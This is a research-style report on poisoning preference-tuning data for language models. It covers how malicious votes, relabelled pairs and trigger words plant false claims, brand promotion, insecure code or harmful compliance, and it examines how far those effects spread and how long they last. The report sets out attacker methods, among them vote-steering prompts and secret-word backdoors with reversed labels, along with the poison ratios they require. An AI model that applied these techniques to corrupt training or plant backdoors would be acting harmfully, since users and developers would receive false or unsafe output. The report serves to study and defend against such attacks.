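# Poisoned preference data: spread to unrelated contexts and tests for lasting effects

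## What is poisoned preference data, and what would count as its effect spreading?

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People or automated graders judge the model's answers, and a training procedure then makes answers like the favoured ones more likely. The records of those judgements are *preference data*. Preference data is *poisoned* when someone has made or altered some of the judgements to plant a behaviour, such as praising a brand or writing insecure code. The behaviour that the poisoned examples reward is the *injected behaviour*, and the share of training examples that are poisoned is the *poison ratio*.

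The poisoned records are usually few and often all concern one subject, but their effect might appear on unrelated prompts and might persist after the developer trains the model again. Whether either happens depends on how training on a judgement changes the model.

### From a judgement to a changed model

Preference tuning starts from a model trained on a large body of text and, usually, on example conversations. It then takes three steps.

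1. The model writes answers, typically two to the same prompt, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. A person or a grading program marks one of the two as better, or gives a single answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
3. A training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that favoured answers become likelier.

Suppose the prompt asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. One answer recommends cold water and salt, the other recommends bleach, and the annotator picks the first. The training record contains the prompt, both answers and a single bit for the choice. It doesn't include the reason, which may have been the bleach or the second answer's length or tone.

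The older way of taking the third step goes through a *reward model*, a second network that gives any answer a score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard version, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the preferred answer, $y_l$ for the rejected one and $r_\phi$ for the reward model's score. Training minimises

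$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right].$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, which converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the records. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. A gap of 3 in favour of the preferred answer lowers the loss to 0.05, and a gap of 3 in favour of the other answer raises it to 3.05. If a pair's label is reversed, minimising the loss trains the network to score the worse answer higher.

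The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training pushes up

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability for a frozen copy from before tuning. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for that difference.

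At this stage only the reward model judges the answers, so a false judgement in the preference data acts only through what the reward model learned from it. This can weaken or strengthen the poison. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, found that a poison ratio of 0.5% was enough to corrupt the reward model, but the final language model reliably took on the behaviour only at around 5%. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, used a simpler procedure that samples 32 answers per prompt, keeps the one with the top score and retrains the language model on it. In most of their experiments, a single round doubled the frequency of the injected behaviour.

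### Training without a reward model: DPO and KTO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops the separate reward model. The drift-penalised objective above has a known best solution, in which an answer's probability is its old probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaled. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

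where the rescaling factor $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. The reward-model loss contains only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

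The first logarithm measures how much more likely the preferred answer has become since tuning began, and the second measures the same for the rejected answer. The loss falls as the first increases relative to the second. $\beta$, which previously set the penalty for drift, now sets how much a given gap between the two affects the loss.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, calculated how reversing one label affects this loss. They assumed a simplified model in which a weighted sum of fixed features determines each answer's probability. Reversing a label then shifts the training gradient, the direction in which the parameters move, by $\beta$ times the difference between the two answers' features, with a sign that depends on the original label. In this model the shift doesn't depend on the current parameters, but in a real network it does. A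 false label therefore affects the weight of every feature that differs between the two answers, including features the poisoner never considered.

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) does without pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, built it for single votes and named it after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Its loss is

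$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\right], \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta - z_0)\big) & \text{after an upvote} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta)\big) & \text{after a downvote.} \end{cases}$$

The quantity $r_\theta = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ is again the answer's gain in likelihood. The reference point $z_0$ is the model's overall drift from the frozen copy, so an upvoted answer counts as a gain only if its likelihood rises by more than that drift. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much upvotes and downvotes matter, which helps when one kind is much more common. The leading $\lambda_y$ is whichever of the two weights applies, and it only keeps the loss from going negative. The value $v$ levels off at both ends, faster for a larger $\beta$. Ethayarajh and colleagues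 found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. Votes are therefore a serious source of training data, since they are cheaper and more plentiful than comparisons.

Neither loss distinguishes sincere judgements from malicious ones. At the start of training no answer has gained or lost likelihood, so every pair has the same weight under DPO, $\beta/2$, and every upvote has weight $\lambda_D\beta/4$ under KTO. Later in training, DPO gives more weight to pairs whose labels the model still contradicts, while KTO gives almost none to a vote once the answer's likelihood has moved far in the opposite direction. Ethayarajh and colleagues count this property of KTO as protection against mislabelled data. The protection is probably weaker against deliberate poison. If nobody else votes on the poisoned subject, the clean data may do little to move the answer's likelihood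 in the opposite direction.

### Who can corrupt the data

Potential poisoners differ in how much of a record they control, and so in what they can plant.

The weakest attacker is an annotator who only assigns labels. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) describes this as arguably the most realistic case. Such an annotator cannot introduce a claim that neither answer contains. In some pipelines, annotators also write the prompts. Rando and Tramèr study this arrangement, in which the annotator labels two answers the model gives to the annotator's own prompt.

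Suppliers of public datasets have far more freedom. Comparisons are expensive to collect, so developers often reuse published ones, and Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) point out in *PoisonBench* that a model's owner usually lacks a full record of where they came from. Baumgärtner and colleagues simulated a supplier who adds pairs to two well-known collections. The simulated attacker took prompts from the collections, had another language model write the poisoned answers, and set the labels. They added 3,500 pairs to the larger collection, which had 349,000 training pairs, for a poison ratio of 1%. That collection takes its preferences from votes on Reddit, so anyone with an account there could already influence it slightly.

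The last group is ordinary chatbot users. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, describe the ChatGPT interface of May 2023. It had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and let users who requested a second answer rate it as better, worse or the same, so users could supply both single votes and comparisons. Some of this feedback does reach training. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, an April 2025 update included an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. A user controls the prompt and the vote, while the model always writes the answer. The user can still influence the answer, because a prompt can make a particular answer likely. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) relied on this influence in their user-vote experiment in *LLM Hypnosis*.

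| Poisoner | Prompt | Answers | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator who only labels | no control | no control | full control |
| Annotator who also writes prompts | full control | indirect, through the prompt | full control |
| Supplier of a public dataset | full control | full control | full control |
| User who votes | full control | indirect, through the prompt | full control |

Poison need not involve a false label, although the last column suggests that it always does. *DPOison-VL* (2026) studies models that take images as well as text. Its attacker makes small changes to the images and contributes pairs in which the preferred answer really is better. A check that looks only for wrong labels would miss every such pair. However, this attacker needs access to the inner workings of the initial model, which an ordinary voter lacks.

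### A ladder of distance

"The poison spread" can mean that the model gives the planted answer to a reworded question, or that its behavior has changed generally. This report sorts such claims into six levels. In the hypothetical examples, poisoned votes have rewarded answers that recommend one brand of olive oil.

| Rung | What the tester tries | Example of an effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The poisoned prompts themselves | Asked which oil to fry with, the model names the brand |
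| 1 | Paraphrases | Asked what is good for frying eggs, it names the brand |
| 2 | The same subject in another format | It picks the brand in a multiple-choice question, or puts it on a shopping list |
| 3 | The same behaviour on a new subject | Asked how to start running, it pushes a brand of shoe |
| 4 | A different behaviour of a related kind | Asked to review a phone, it leaves out the faults |
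| 5 | General benchmarks | Its score on a school mathematics test changes |

Effects on rungs 1 and 2 are *near transfer*, and effects on rungs 3 to 5 are *far transfer*. The rungs are only an ordering, so the step from 2 to 3 may be much longer than the step from 0 to 1. People will also disagree about borderline prompts, such as whether a question about salad dressing is a paraphrase or a new subject.

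The *attack success rate* is the share of target prompts, those on which the poisoner wants the injected behaviour, that produce it. The *spillover rate* is the share of all other prompts that produce it. Neither rate is of much use on rungs 4 and 5, where testers are looking for effects other than the injected behaviour. An unchanged benchmark score on rung 5 also doesn't rule out effects on rungs 3 and 4, since a model can promote shoes and still do arithmetic correctly. On every rung, testers compare the poisoned model with a *clean control*, a model trained in the same way on the same data without the poison. If the poison ties the behaviour to a *trigger*, a feature of the prompt such as an odd word, they have to test every rung both with and without the trigger.

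How far an effect has spread depends on which prompts were poisoned. Baumgärtner and colleagues attached their poisoned answers to prompts drawn at random from the whole collection, then tested on held-out prompts from the same source. The attack worked on prompts the model had never seen, but the poisoned prompts had already covered that range of subjects, so we can infer little about transfer from a narrow set of subjects to distant ones. A high attack success rate on "unseen prompts" is evidence of far transfer only if the poisoned prompts did not cover the subjects tested.

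### Two meanings of "persistent"

Papers on poisoning use "persistent" for at least two findings that need separate evidence. One is that the injected behaviour appears in contexts the poisoned data didn't cover. The other is that the behaviour survives further training. Either can happen without the other. A model might show the behaviour only in the contexts the poisoned data covered but keep it through extensive retraining, or show it everywhere and lose it after a little retraining.

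Hillel and colleagues write of "persistent, system-wide changes" from one user's votes, but in their main experiments they test the model in other settings right after the poisoned tuning, with no further training. They also write that the effects persist under both KTO and DPO, meaning only that either loss produces them. Rando and Tramèr use "persist" for poison that carries over from the reward model to the final language model, which are two stages of a single training run. From here on, *persistence* means only survival through later training, and *transfer* means the appearance of a behaviour in other contexts.

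## Can votes from one user change what a model says in other settings?

A chatbot user who wants to plant a false claim can only type prompts and vote on the replies. Hilel and colleagues list three reasons developers have thought such votes harmless: many sincere users should outweigh one malicious user, preference tuning seems to change a model's tone and style more than its factual knowledge, and a user can vote only on answers the model itself wrote.

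Their experiments weaken the second and third reasons more than the first. After tuning on a few hundred malicious votes, a small model often favoured a planted claim in a multiple-choice test on the same subject, but rarely stated it when asked a plain question. The exception was insecure code, which the model wrote freely.

### How a voter gets a false answer into the data

The attacker gives the model an ordinary answer and a false one and prompts it to pick one at random. The attacker then upvotes the false answer when it appears or downvotes the ordinary one. The developer receives a record of a real prompt, reply and vote.

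Hilel and colleagues want such a prompt to resemble the ones the attacker hopes to influence. It should also produce the false answer fairly often, because a user cannot upvote an answer that never appears. But it shouldn't produce the false answer every time, because tuning would then have little left to increase.

A short calculation shows how the second and third conditions trade off. Suppose the model gives only the two answers, and gives the false one with probability $p$. The attacker gets to upvote it in a share $p$ of attempts. Each upvote raises $\log p$, and the slope of $\log p$ with respect to the log-odds of the false answer is $1-p$. At the start of KTO training every upvote has the same weight, so the average push per attempt is proportional to

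$$p(1-p).$$

This is largest at $p = 0.5$, where it equals 0.25. At $p = 0.99$ or $p = 0.01$ it is about 0.01. Downvoting the ordinary answer adds a second term of the same form, so the best value of $p$ doesn't change.

Models do come close to an even split. On a 2026 workshop poster, Hilel and colleagues report that the attacker's prompt drew the false answer 68% of the time from Zephyr-7B, about 47% from Qwen 2.5 and 43% from GPT-5, a much larger commercial model. By the formula, all three rates give at least 87% of the largest possible push. GPT-5 was tested only on this first step, because the tuning experiments used small open models.

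### What the training runs contained

The team mainly used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open chatbot with 7 billion parameters, and ran a check on Qwen 2.5-7B. A standard run had 2,000 training examples, a tenth of them poisoned. The rest came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers that stood in for honest users' votes. The team trained with KTO for one pass over the data, or about 60 updates. They adjusted only a small set of added parameters, which is a common way to save computing time.

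Hilel and colleagues tried to plant three kinds of behaviour:

- claims about invented things, chiefly an imaginary jungle animal called a wag
- four false headlines, about Apple, the S&P 500 share index, the US Federal Reserve and US unemployment
- code that connects to a financial website without checking the site's identity, which lets an eavesdropper intercept the traffic

The team chose UltraFeedback as the honest data because Zephyr had already trained on it, so the clean examples would barely change the model. This isolates the effect of the poison well, but it also means the clean data does little to counteract the poison. Fresh votes from real users would change the model in new ways, and some of those users might ask about the Federal Reserve.

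### Results when the test supplies the answers

The main measure was a forced-choice test that paired each question about the invented animal or the news with an ordinary answer and a false one. The score is the share of questions on which the model gave the false answer the higher probability. The table shows these scores beside the results of open-ended tests, in which the model writes its own answer.

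| Injected behaviour | Attacker's access | Forced choice, before | Forced choice, after | Open-ended, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims about an invented animal | Votes | 5% | 51% | Mostly absent |
| The same, with the ordinary question added to the attacker's prompt | Votes | 5% | 65% | Mostly absent |
| The same | Direct access to the training data | 5% | 97% | 93% |
| False financial news | Votes | 34% | 80.7% | Mostly absent |
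| Insecure code | Votes | 0–3% | 53% | 60% |

The three rows on the invented animal come from runs with the same number of poisoned examples, but those examples differed in how closely they resembled the test question. When the attacker's prompt contained only the choice between two statements, the false answer won on 51% of questions. Adding the ordinary question to that prompt raised the figure to 65%. An attacker with direct access could attach the false answer to the ordinary question without any framing, which raised it to 97%. Even with these small differences, the effect shrank as the poisoned prompts became less like the test prompts.

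The votes clearly changed the model, which picked the false answer on only 5% of questions before tuning and 51% after. But a model with no preference between the two answers would score about 50%, so tuning may have only erased the model's preference for the ordinary answer. The scores of 65% and 97% are harder to explain that way.

In the false news test, poisoning raised the rate at which the model favoured the false headline from about a third to 80.7%. That rise of 47 percentage points is about the same as the rise from 5% to 51% for the invented animal. Hilel and colleagues attribute the higher starting rate for false news to the weakness of a 7-billion-parameter model. The workshop poster gives 86.7% for what seems to be the same test, which doesn't change this conclusion.

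The insecure-code run used much more poison, with 2,000 malicious votes among its 5,000 examples (40%). Hilel and colleagues describe the attack as needing only hundreds of votes, which fits their other experiments better than this one. The code questions also offered three answers instead of two, so a score of 53% is further above chance than it would be on the animal questions.

### Does honest feedback dilute the poison?

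To test the effect of dose, the team varied the number of poisoned news examples from 0 to 1,000 and the number of clean ones from 0 to 10,000. They trained 240 models for each combination, 60 per headline. The controls, trained with clean examples and no poison, scored 27% with 2,000 clean examples and 32% with 10,000.

The paper reports 73% success with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, a poison ratio of about 1%. However, an earlier version says success reached 73% when the number of poisoned examples rose from 0 to 1,000, ten times as many, again with 10,000 clean ones. The lower number needs confirmation before anyone uses it to judge how few votes are enough.

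Hilel and colleagues conclude on their poster that the poison's effect scales with the absolute number of malicious votes, in line with the title claim of *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They add that ordinary feedback even helps the poison generalise. The figures in the earlier version of the paper only roughly fit the first conclusion. With 1,000 poisoned examples, success was 85% among 2,000 clean examples and 73% among 10,000, so five times as much honest feedback diluted the poison, but only weakly. More clean data didn't help the attacker, at least on this forced-choice measure. Zephyr had already been trained on all the clean data, so feedback that was new to the model might dilute the poison more.

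### Results when the model writes its own answer

In the open-ended tests, the planted claims about the animal and the news mostly did not appear. Heavier poisoning made them appear somewhat more often. The paper reports a rate of 16% when 5,000 of 10,000 training examples were poisoned, a far larger share than one voter could plausibly supply. The poster gives open-ended rates of 11% for the animal and 8% for the news "at large training data volume".

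Forced-choice and open-ended scores can differ this much because a forced choice measures only which of two sentences is more probable, however improbable both are. As an invented example, suppose a model asked what a wag is writes a particular ordinary sentence once in 1,000 answers and a particular false sentence once in 100,000. Tuning then makes the false sentence 200 times more likely and doesn't change the ordinary one. The false sentence now appears once in 500 answers, so it wins the forced choice, but a user who asks the question will almost never see it. Even if ten other wordings of the false claim became just as likely, about 2% of answers would contain the claim.

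The forced-choice test may also have been unusually similar to the attack. The poster shows the test question with both answers printed below it. The attacker's prompt likewise contained an ordinary statement and a false one, and the votes rewarded the model for choosing the false one. The model could therefore have learned only to pick this kind of sentence when it appears in the prompt. That would raise the forced-choice score without affecting answers to a plain question, which gives the model no sentences to choose from. This conjecture could be tested by scoring the two answers without printing them in the prompt.

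The runs with direct access to the data support the idea that the attacker's framing was the obstacle. There the model wrote the planted claims in 93% of open-ended answers, from the same number of poisoned examples and with the same training method. So a 7-billion-parameter model can learn an invented fact from 200 upvotes well enough to state it unprompted. Most of the effect disappeared when the model had to carry the lesson from the attacker's prompt to the plain question. (With direct access there was hardly any distance to cover, since the poisoned examples used the plain question itself.)

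The heavier dose of poisoned data is one likely reason insecure code appeared in 60% of open-ended answers. The task may be another. Someone who asks for code to contact a website will get a line that makes the connection whether or not the model is poisoned, and the planted flaw is a small change to that line. To produce a false headline, the model has to introduce a new claim unprompted. The attacker's coding prompt also contained an ordinary request for code, and the upvoted reply was a complete, ordinary-looking answer to it, so the training example was close to what an open-ended test would ask for. The experiments don't separate these explanations, because no run used the same mix of data for the news or the animal as for the code.

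### Does the gap depend on the training method?

Most of the experiments used KTO. Under DPO, which trains on pairs of answers, the effects were weaker. The paper reports 11% for DPO but doesn't make clear what that percentage measures. The poster also gives 11% as the open-ended rate for the invented animal, without mentioning DPO. The DPO result is therefore evidence that the attack doesn't rely on KTO alone, but it says little about how large the effect is.

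No independent group appears to have published a direct replication as of October 2026. The closest parallel is *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026), which poisoned DPO data to make models speak negatively about artificial intelligence. The attacker in that paper supplies the dataset and writes both answers in each pair, and so has much more control than a voter. In each poisoned pair, the preferred answer took a negative stance on AI and the rejected one gave similar information without that stance. A tenth of the pairs were poisoned, and training made one pass over the data.

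| Model | Poisoned pairs on which the model favours the planted answer | New AI-related prompts on which it writes a negative answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 6.5% before, 98.7% after | 1% before, 30% after |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% before, 99.6% after | 1% before, 7% after |

Both models learned the planted preference almost perfectly, but neither showed it in most of its own writing. Qwen showed it much less than the other model despite learning it slightly better, so a tester who looked only at the comparison of answers would have wrongly ranked Qwen as the more affected model in its writing.

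Wu and colleagues suggest that DPO's loss may be responsible for the drop. The loss depends only on how much the log-probability of the preferred answer has risen relative to that of the rejected answer. If training lowers the first by 2 and the second by 10, the gap grows by 8 and the loss falls, even though the model is now less likely to write the planted answer it was trained to prefer. It is uncertain whether this happened in their runs. The forced-choice figures also come from training pairs, while the open-ended figures come from new prompts, so part of the drop could be ordinary failure to generalise.

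DPO can still produce planted answers in free text. *DPOison-VL* reports that a small vision-language model gave the attacker's answer in about 80% of free-form responses on one task, at a poison ratio of 8%. Human raters agreed with the automated count to within a percentage point. The attacker supplies the preference pairs and alters the images, so this result resembles the direct-access runs on Zephyr more than the runs with votes. In both this attack and the direct-access runs, the attacker could place the planted answer directly after the kind of prompt that the test would use.

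### How far from the poisoned prompts did the tests go?

Hilel and colleagues conclude that feedback from "narrow, controlled contexts can generalize widely". Their tests leave the attacker's context in one respect, because the prompts no longer contain the instruction to choose at random. Votes on contrived prompts can therefore affect responses to prompts that are not contrived, at least for forced choices and for code.

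In every other respect the tests stayed close to the training data. Each model answered questions about the subject it was poisoned on, such as wags or the Federal Reserve. The false answers in the tests came from the same bank of generated statements as the training examples. In the runs that scored 65%, the poisoned prompts even included the ordinary question about the animal. These effects are on rungs 1 and 2 of the ladder of distance (a reworded question or a new format on the same subject), so the finding is near transfer.

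The paper doesn't report whether models poisoned on one news headline also gave more false answers about another. Each model had one poisoned headline, so the team could have tested this with little extra work by asking the models poisoned on Apple about unemployment, and the reverse. More false answers than in the clean controls would have been evidence of far transfer, while no increase would have been evidence that the effect was limited to the poisoned subject. The paper's coding tests also don't show whether the model would write other kinds of security flaw.

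The only measurement far from the poisoned subjects was TinyMMLU, a reduced version of a general-knowledge exam. It is so small that a shift of a point or two means little. The score went from 63.2% to 62.9% with direct access to the data and stayed around 60% in the runs with votes. This is good evidence that the attack doesn't damage the model's general ability, which matters because a developer would notice such damage. But a steady score is almost no evidence about whether the attack's effects spread to unrelated contexts.

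In their abstract, Hilel and colleagues also call the changes "durable knowledge-level updates", but their experiments included no later training, so how long the changes last is unknown. *DPOison-VL* describes an effect that persists through five passes of DPO, but all five passes used the poisoned data. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the effect would survive later training on other data.

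### Would one voter matter to a deployed chatbot?

The experiment gives the attacker a large share of the data. One person could cast two hundred votes, but on a service with millions of users, those votes would make up far less than 1% of the feedback. That small share would offer little protection if the attack depends on the number of malicious votes rather than their share. However, the tests used at most 10,000 clean examples, and they already show some dilution at that size.

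Companies may also use votes less directly than the experiment assumes. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots in production, describes models trained to predict whether a user will give a thumbs-up. The team judged these predictions unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. Users tended not to give a thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a useful clarifying question, but to give one during pleasantries at the end of a conversation. The ratio of upvotes to downvotes also varied by type of task, so a model could predict votes by recognising the task instead of judging the answer. The team used the predictions only as extra scores for ranking sampled answers.

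In a system like that, a malicious vote has to change a prediction model before it can change the chatbot. This probably makes it harder to plant a claim about one obscure subject, but nobody has run the voting attack through such a pipeline. The sampling experiments by Baumgärtner and colleagues showed that ranking isn't safe in itself.

In the earlier version of the paper, Hilel and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few claims on one small model, and that companies may already filter out this kind of feedback. They say they contacted the major providers before publication.

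## Does a planted behaviour stay tied to its trigger?

The malicious votes on news and invented animals rewarded a false claim wherever its subject came up. An attacker who controls the training prompts can instead add a trigger to the poisoned ones, so that the model misbehaves only when the trigger is present. Researchers call this a *backdoor*. It is hard to notice because a developer who tests the model on ordinary prompts sees nothing wrong.

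A planted behaviour usually stays tied to its trigger. In the largest set of tests, whenever a model inserted a planted name into more than half of its answers to triggered prompts, the name appeared in under 4% of its answers to prompts without the trigger. But a model may learn a broader trigger than the attacker used. Poisoned data tied to the years 2024 and 2025 also changed answers to prompts dated 2026 and 2027.

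### A secret word that unlocks harmful answers

Rando and Tramèr tried to plant a very general behaviour, which was to comply with any harmful request that ends in a secret word. They took about 42,500 public comparisons in which annotators had marked the less harmful of two answers. In a random share of these, they added the word to the prompt and reversed the label.

The reward model learned this from a small share of poisoned data. Before poisoning, it scored the safer answer higher in 73% of test pairs. At a poison ratio of 0.5%, it scored the safer answer higher in 74.5% of ordinary pairs, but in only 42.5% of pairs whose prompt contained the trigger word. At 10%, the figures were 74.1% and 27.2%. A developer who checked accuracy only on ordinary pairs would therefore miss the poisoning.

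About 5% of the preference data had to be poisoned for the attack to work on the final language models. These models then gave harmful answers to new requests that included the secret word, but stayed as harmless as before when it was absent. Rando and Tramèr report that the word also worked on subjects that were not in the training data. However, they poisoned a random sample of the whole dataset, so the poisoned examples probably covered most kinds of harmful request.

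Another run is more informative about spread because it poisoned only prompts about murder. A poisoning ratio of 3% was enough to plant the backdoor, although the same ratio had failed in a single round of training when the poisoned prompts covered all subjects. The backdoor worked well on murder prompts but had "limited generalization to other harmful topics", so the behaviour depended on the prompt's subject as well as the trigger word.

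The reward model's error seems to have spread further than the language model's behaviour. After the murder-only poisoning, the reward model preferred the safer answer in 30% of triggered test pairs, compared with 38% after random poisoning at the same ratio. The paper describes a single test set for all its reward models, so these pairs seem to cover every subject. The language model's behaviour probably spread less because the next training stage reused the reward model's training prompts. The secret word therefore appeared only in requests about murder, and the language model could not earn a high score for a harmful answer to a triggered request about another subject, such as fraud.

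Rando and Tramèr also trained models to imitate the preferred answers, with no reward model. In these models the secret word did not work on new prompts and subjects, so they credit reinforcement learning with the wider effect. But when Fu and colleagues poisoned the imitation stage to make models mention a planted name, three models did so in 86% to 97% of answers to new triggered prompts, on average. Imitation may have been enough for the name but not for harmful answers because the name is the same word every time, while each harmful request needs a different answer.

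### What happens without a trigger

Baumgärtner and colleagues used no trigger. They tried to make a model praise or criticise one of six targets, such as Coca Cola or Pfizer, and tested every combination of target and sentiment on two datasets, at poison ratios of 1% and 4.6%. They counted an attack as successful if the planted mentions became more common over three rounds of training and ended up in at least 10% of test answers. Eighteen of the 24 attacks succeeded. Ten of the twelve attempts to plant praise ended with the target in at least 95% of answers, even when the prompt had nothing to do with the target.

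Other behaviours are much harder to plant without a trigger. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) reversed preference labels to make models trained with DPO more harmful. With a trigger, reversing 4% to 5% of the labels at random was enough. Without one, they tested poisoning rates of 25% and 50%, and even carefully chosen poisoned examples were less effective than randomly chosen ones with a trigger.

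The difference probably arises because honest data contradicts some kinds of poison more than others. Reversed labels on ordinary harmful requests conflict with thousands of honest labels on similar requests. Hardly any honest comparisons contain a secret word, and few mention Coca Cola, so little honest data contradicts those kinds of poison.

### How often the behaviour appears without its trigger

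Fu and colleagues measured this most systematically. They used DPO to train 22 models, with half a billion to 32 billion parameters, and tried two kinds of attack:

- *Content injection* inserted a name or topic (Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration) into the preferred answers, at a poison ratio of 3%.
- *Alignment deterioration* reversed labels to lower one quality of the answers (helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty or instruction-following), at a ratio of 5%.

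In both, the trigger was a short, ordinary question at the end of the prompt. For content injection, the two scores are

$$\text{attack success} = f_{\text{trigger}} - f_{\text{clean}}, \qquad \text{stealth} = 1 - \left|f_{\text{no trigger}} - f_{\text{clean}}\right|.$$

Here $f_{\text{trigger}}$ and $f_{\text{no trigger}}$ are the shares of the poisoned model's answers that mention the name, with and without the trigger, and $f_{\text{clean}}$ is the share for the clean control. A stealth score near 100% means the poisoned model mentions the name about as often as the control does on prompts without the trigger. For alignment deterioration, a reward model's average ratings replace the shares, and attack success is the drop in rating.

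Average attack success for content injection varied widely between models, from 0.7% in Yi-1.5-9b to 82% in Qwen-1.5-14b. Larger models were more vulnerable in the Qwen-2.5 family but less vulnerable in Yi-1.5. Results also varied by target within a model. In Llama-3-8b, content injection reached 86% success for Trump but 6% for Tesla. The other attack lowered that model's helpfulness rating by 48 points when it targeted helpfulness, but lowered its honesty rating by only 7 when it targeted honesty.

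Average stealth scores were above 97% for every model except Llama-2-13b, which scored 93% on content injection. But a high stealth score doesn't prove that the trigger controls the behaviour, because a model that barely learned the behaviour also scores near 100%. Comparing mentions with and without the trigger is more informative. The clean controls mention each name in under 0.5% of answers, so any larger shortfall from a 100% stealth score must come from extra mentions.

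| Model and planted name | Extra mentions with the trigger | Extra mentions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5-14b, Starbucks | 97.5% | 0.4% |
| Llama-2-7b, immigration | 72.4% | 3.7% |
| Llama-2-13b, Starbucks | 25.2% | 16.2% |
| Llama-2-13b, Tesla | 11.1% | 8.9% |
| Phi-2, immigration | 8.8% | 7.0% |

The trigger controls the behaviour almost completely in Qwen-1.5-14b. Llama-2-13b mentions Starbucks about two-thirds as often without the trigger as with it, which means much of what it learned was a general habit of mentioning the brand. In Phi-2, the trigger made little difference to how often immigration came up, despite a stealth score of 93% for that topic.

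Out-of-place triggers also produce a stronger behaviour than ordinary ones and separate triggered from untriggered answers more cleanly, presumably because ordinary prompts contain nothing like them. Llama-3-8b mentioned Tesla in only about 6% of triggered answers when the trigger was the ordinary question, but in over 90% when it was either of two out-of-place expressions. The stealth score with those expressions was at least 99.99%.

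The training method also affects how closely a planted behaviour stays tied to its trigger. On Llama-2-7b, Fu and colleagues compared DPO with four alternatives in an attack on helpfulness. IPO, a variant designed to reduce overfitting, had the lowest attack success but also the lowest stealth score, 79% compared with 88% for DPO. The IPO model's helpfulness on ordinary prompts had changed by 21 points, although the score doesn't show whether it rose or fell.

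Fu and colleagues also varied the poison ratio $r$ between 0.01% and 5% and found that the logarithm of the mention rate rose roughly in a straight line. For Tesla in Llama-3-8b, their fit is

$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41.$$

Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the mention rate by $e^{1.43}$, or about 4.2. By their formula, a poison ratio of 0.5% would raise mentions of Tesla from about 5 to about 11 in 8,552 answers, which doesn't seem to support their conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model. The formula also can't hold for all ratios, because the fitted mention rate for Trump in the same model exceeds 100% once the ratio passes 2.7%.

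### What does the model learn as the trigger?

In another experiment by Fu and colleagues, every training prompt stated the current year. The year was 2022 or 2023 in the clean examples and 2024 or 2025 in the poisoned 3%, which rewarded worse answers. The table gives the models' helpfulness ratings, including for years that never appeared in training.

| Year in the prompt | Use in training | Llama-3-8b | Qwen-1.5-14b |
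|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | None | 63.0 | 62.7 |
| 2021 | None | 63.0 | 62.7 |
| 2022 | Clean | 63.0 | 62.9 |
| 2023 | Clean | 63.2 | 63.1 |
| 2024 | Poisoned | 27.5 | 18.8 |
| 2025 | Poisoned | 27.2 | 17.9 |
| 2026 | None | 28.2 | 18.7 |
| 2027 | None | 32.1 | 18.7 |

The models learned a boundary between 2023 and 2024 and applied it to earlier and later years. Their answers for 2026 and 2027 were bad, so they had not just memorised the strings "2024" and "2025". They also answered normally for 2020 and 2021, so they were not treating every unfamiliar year as a trigger.

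The effect can be stronger past the poisoned range than within it. Llama-3-8b's truthfulness rating was about 71 for the early years, 62 and 58 for the two poisoned years, and 53 and 52 for the two years after them. Software version numbers showed a similar but weaker pattern. Poison tied to versions 1.1 and 1.2 also lowered Llama-3-8b's helpfulness at 1.3 and 1.4, to about 56, compared with 63 for versions below 1.0.

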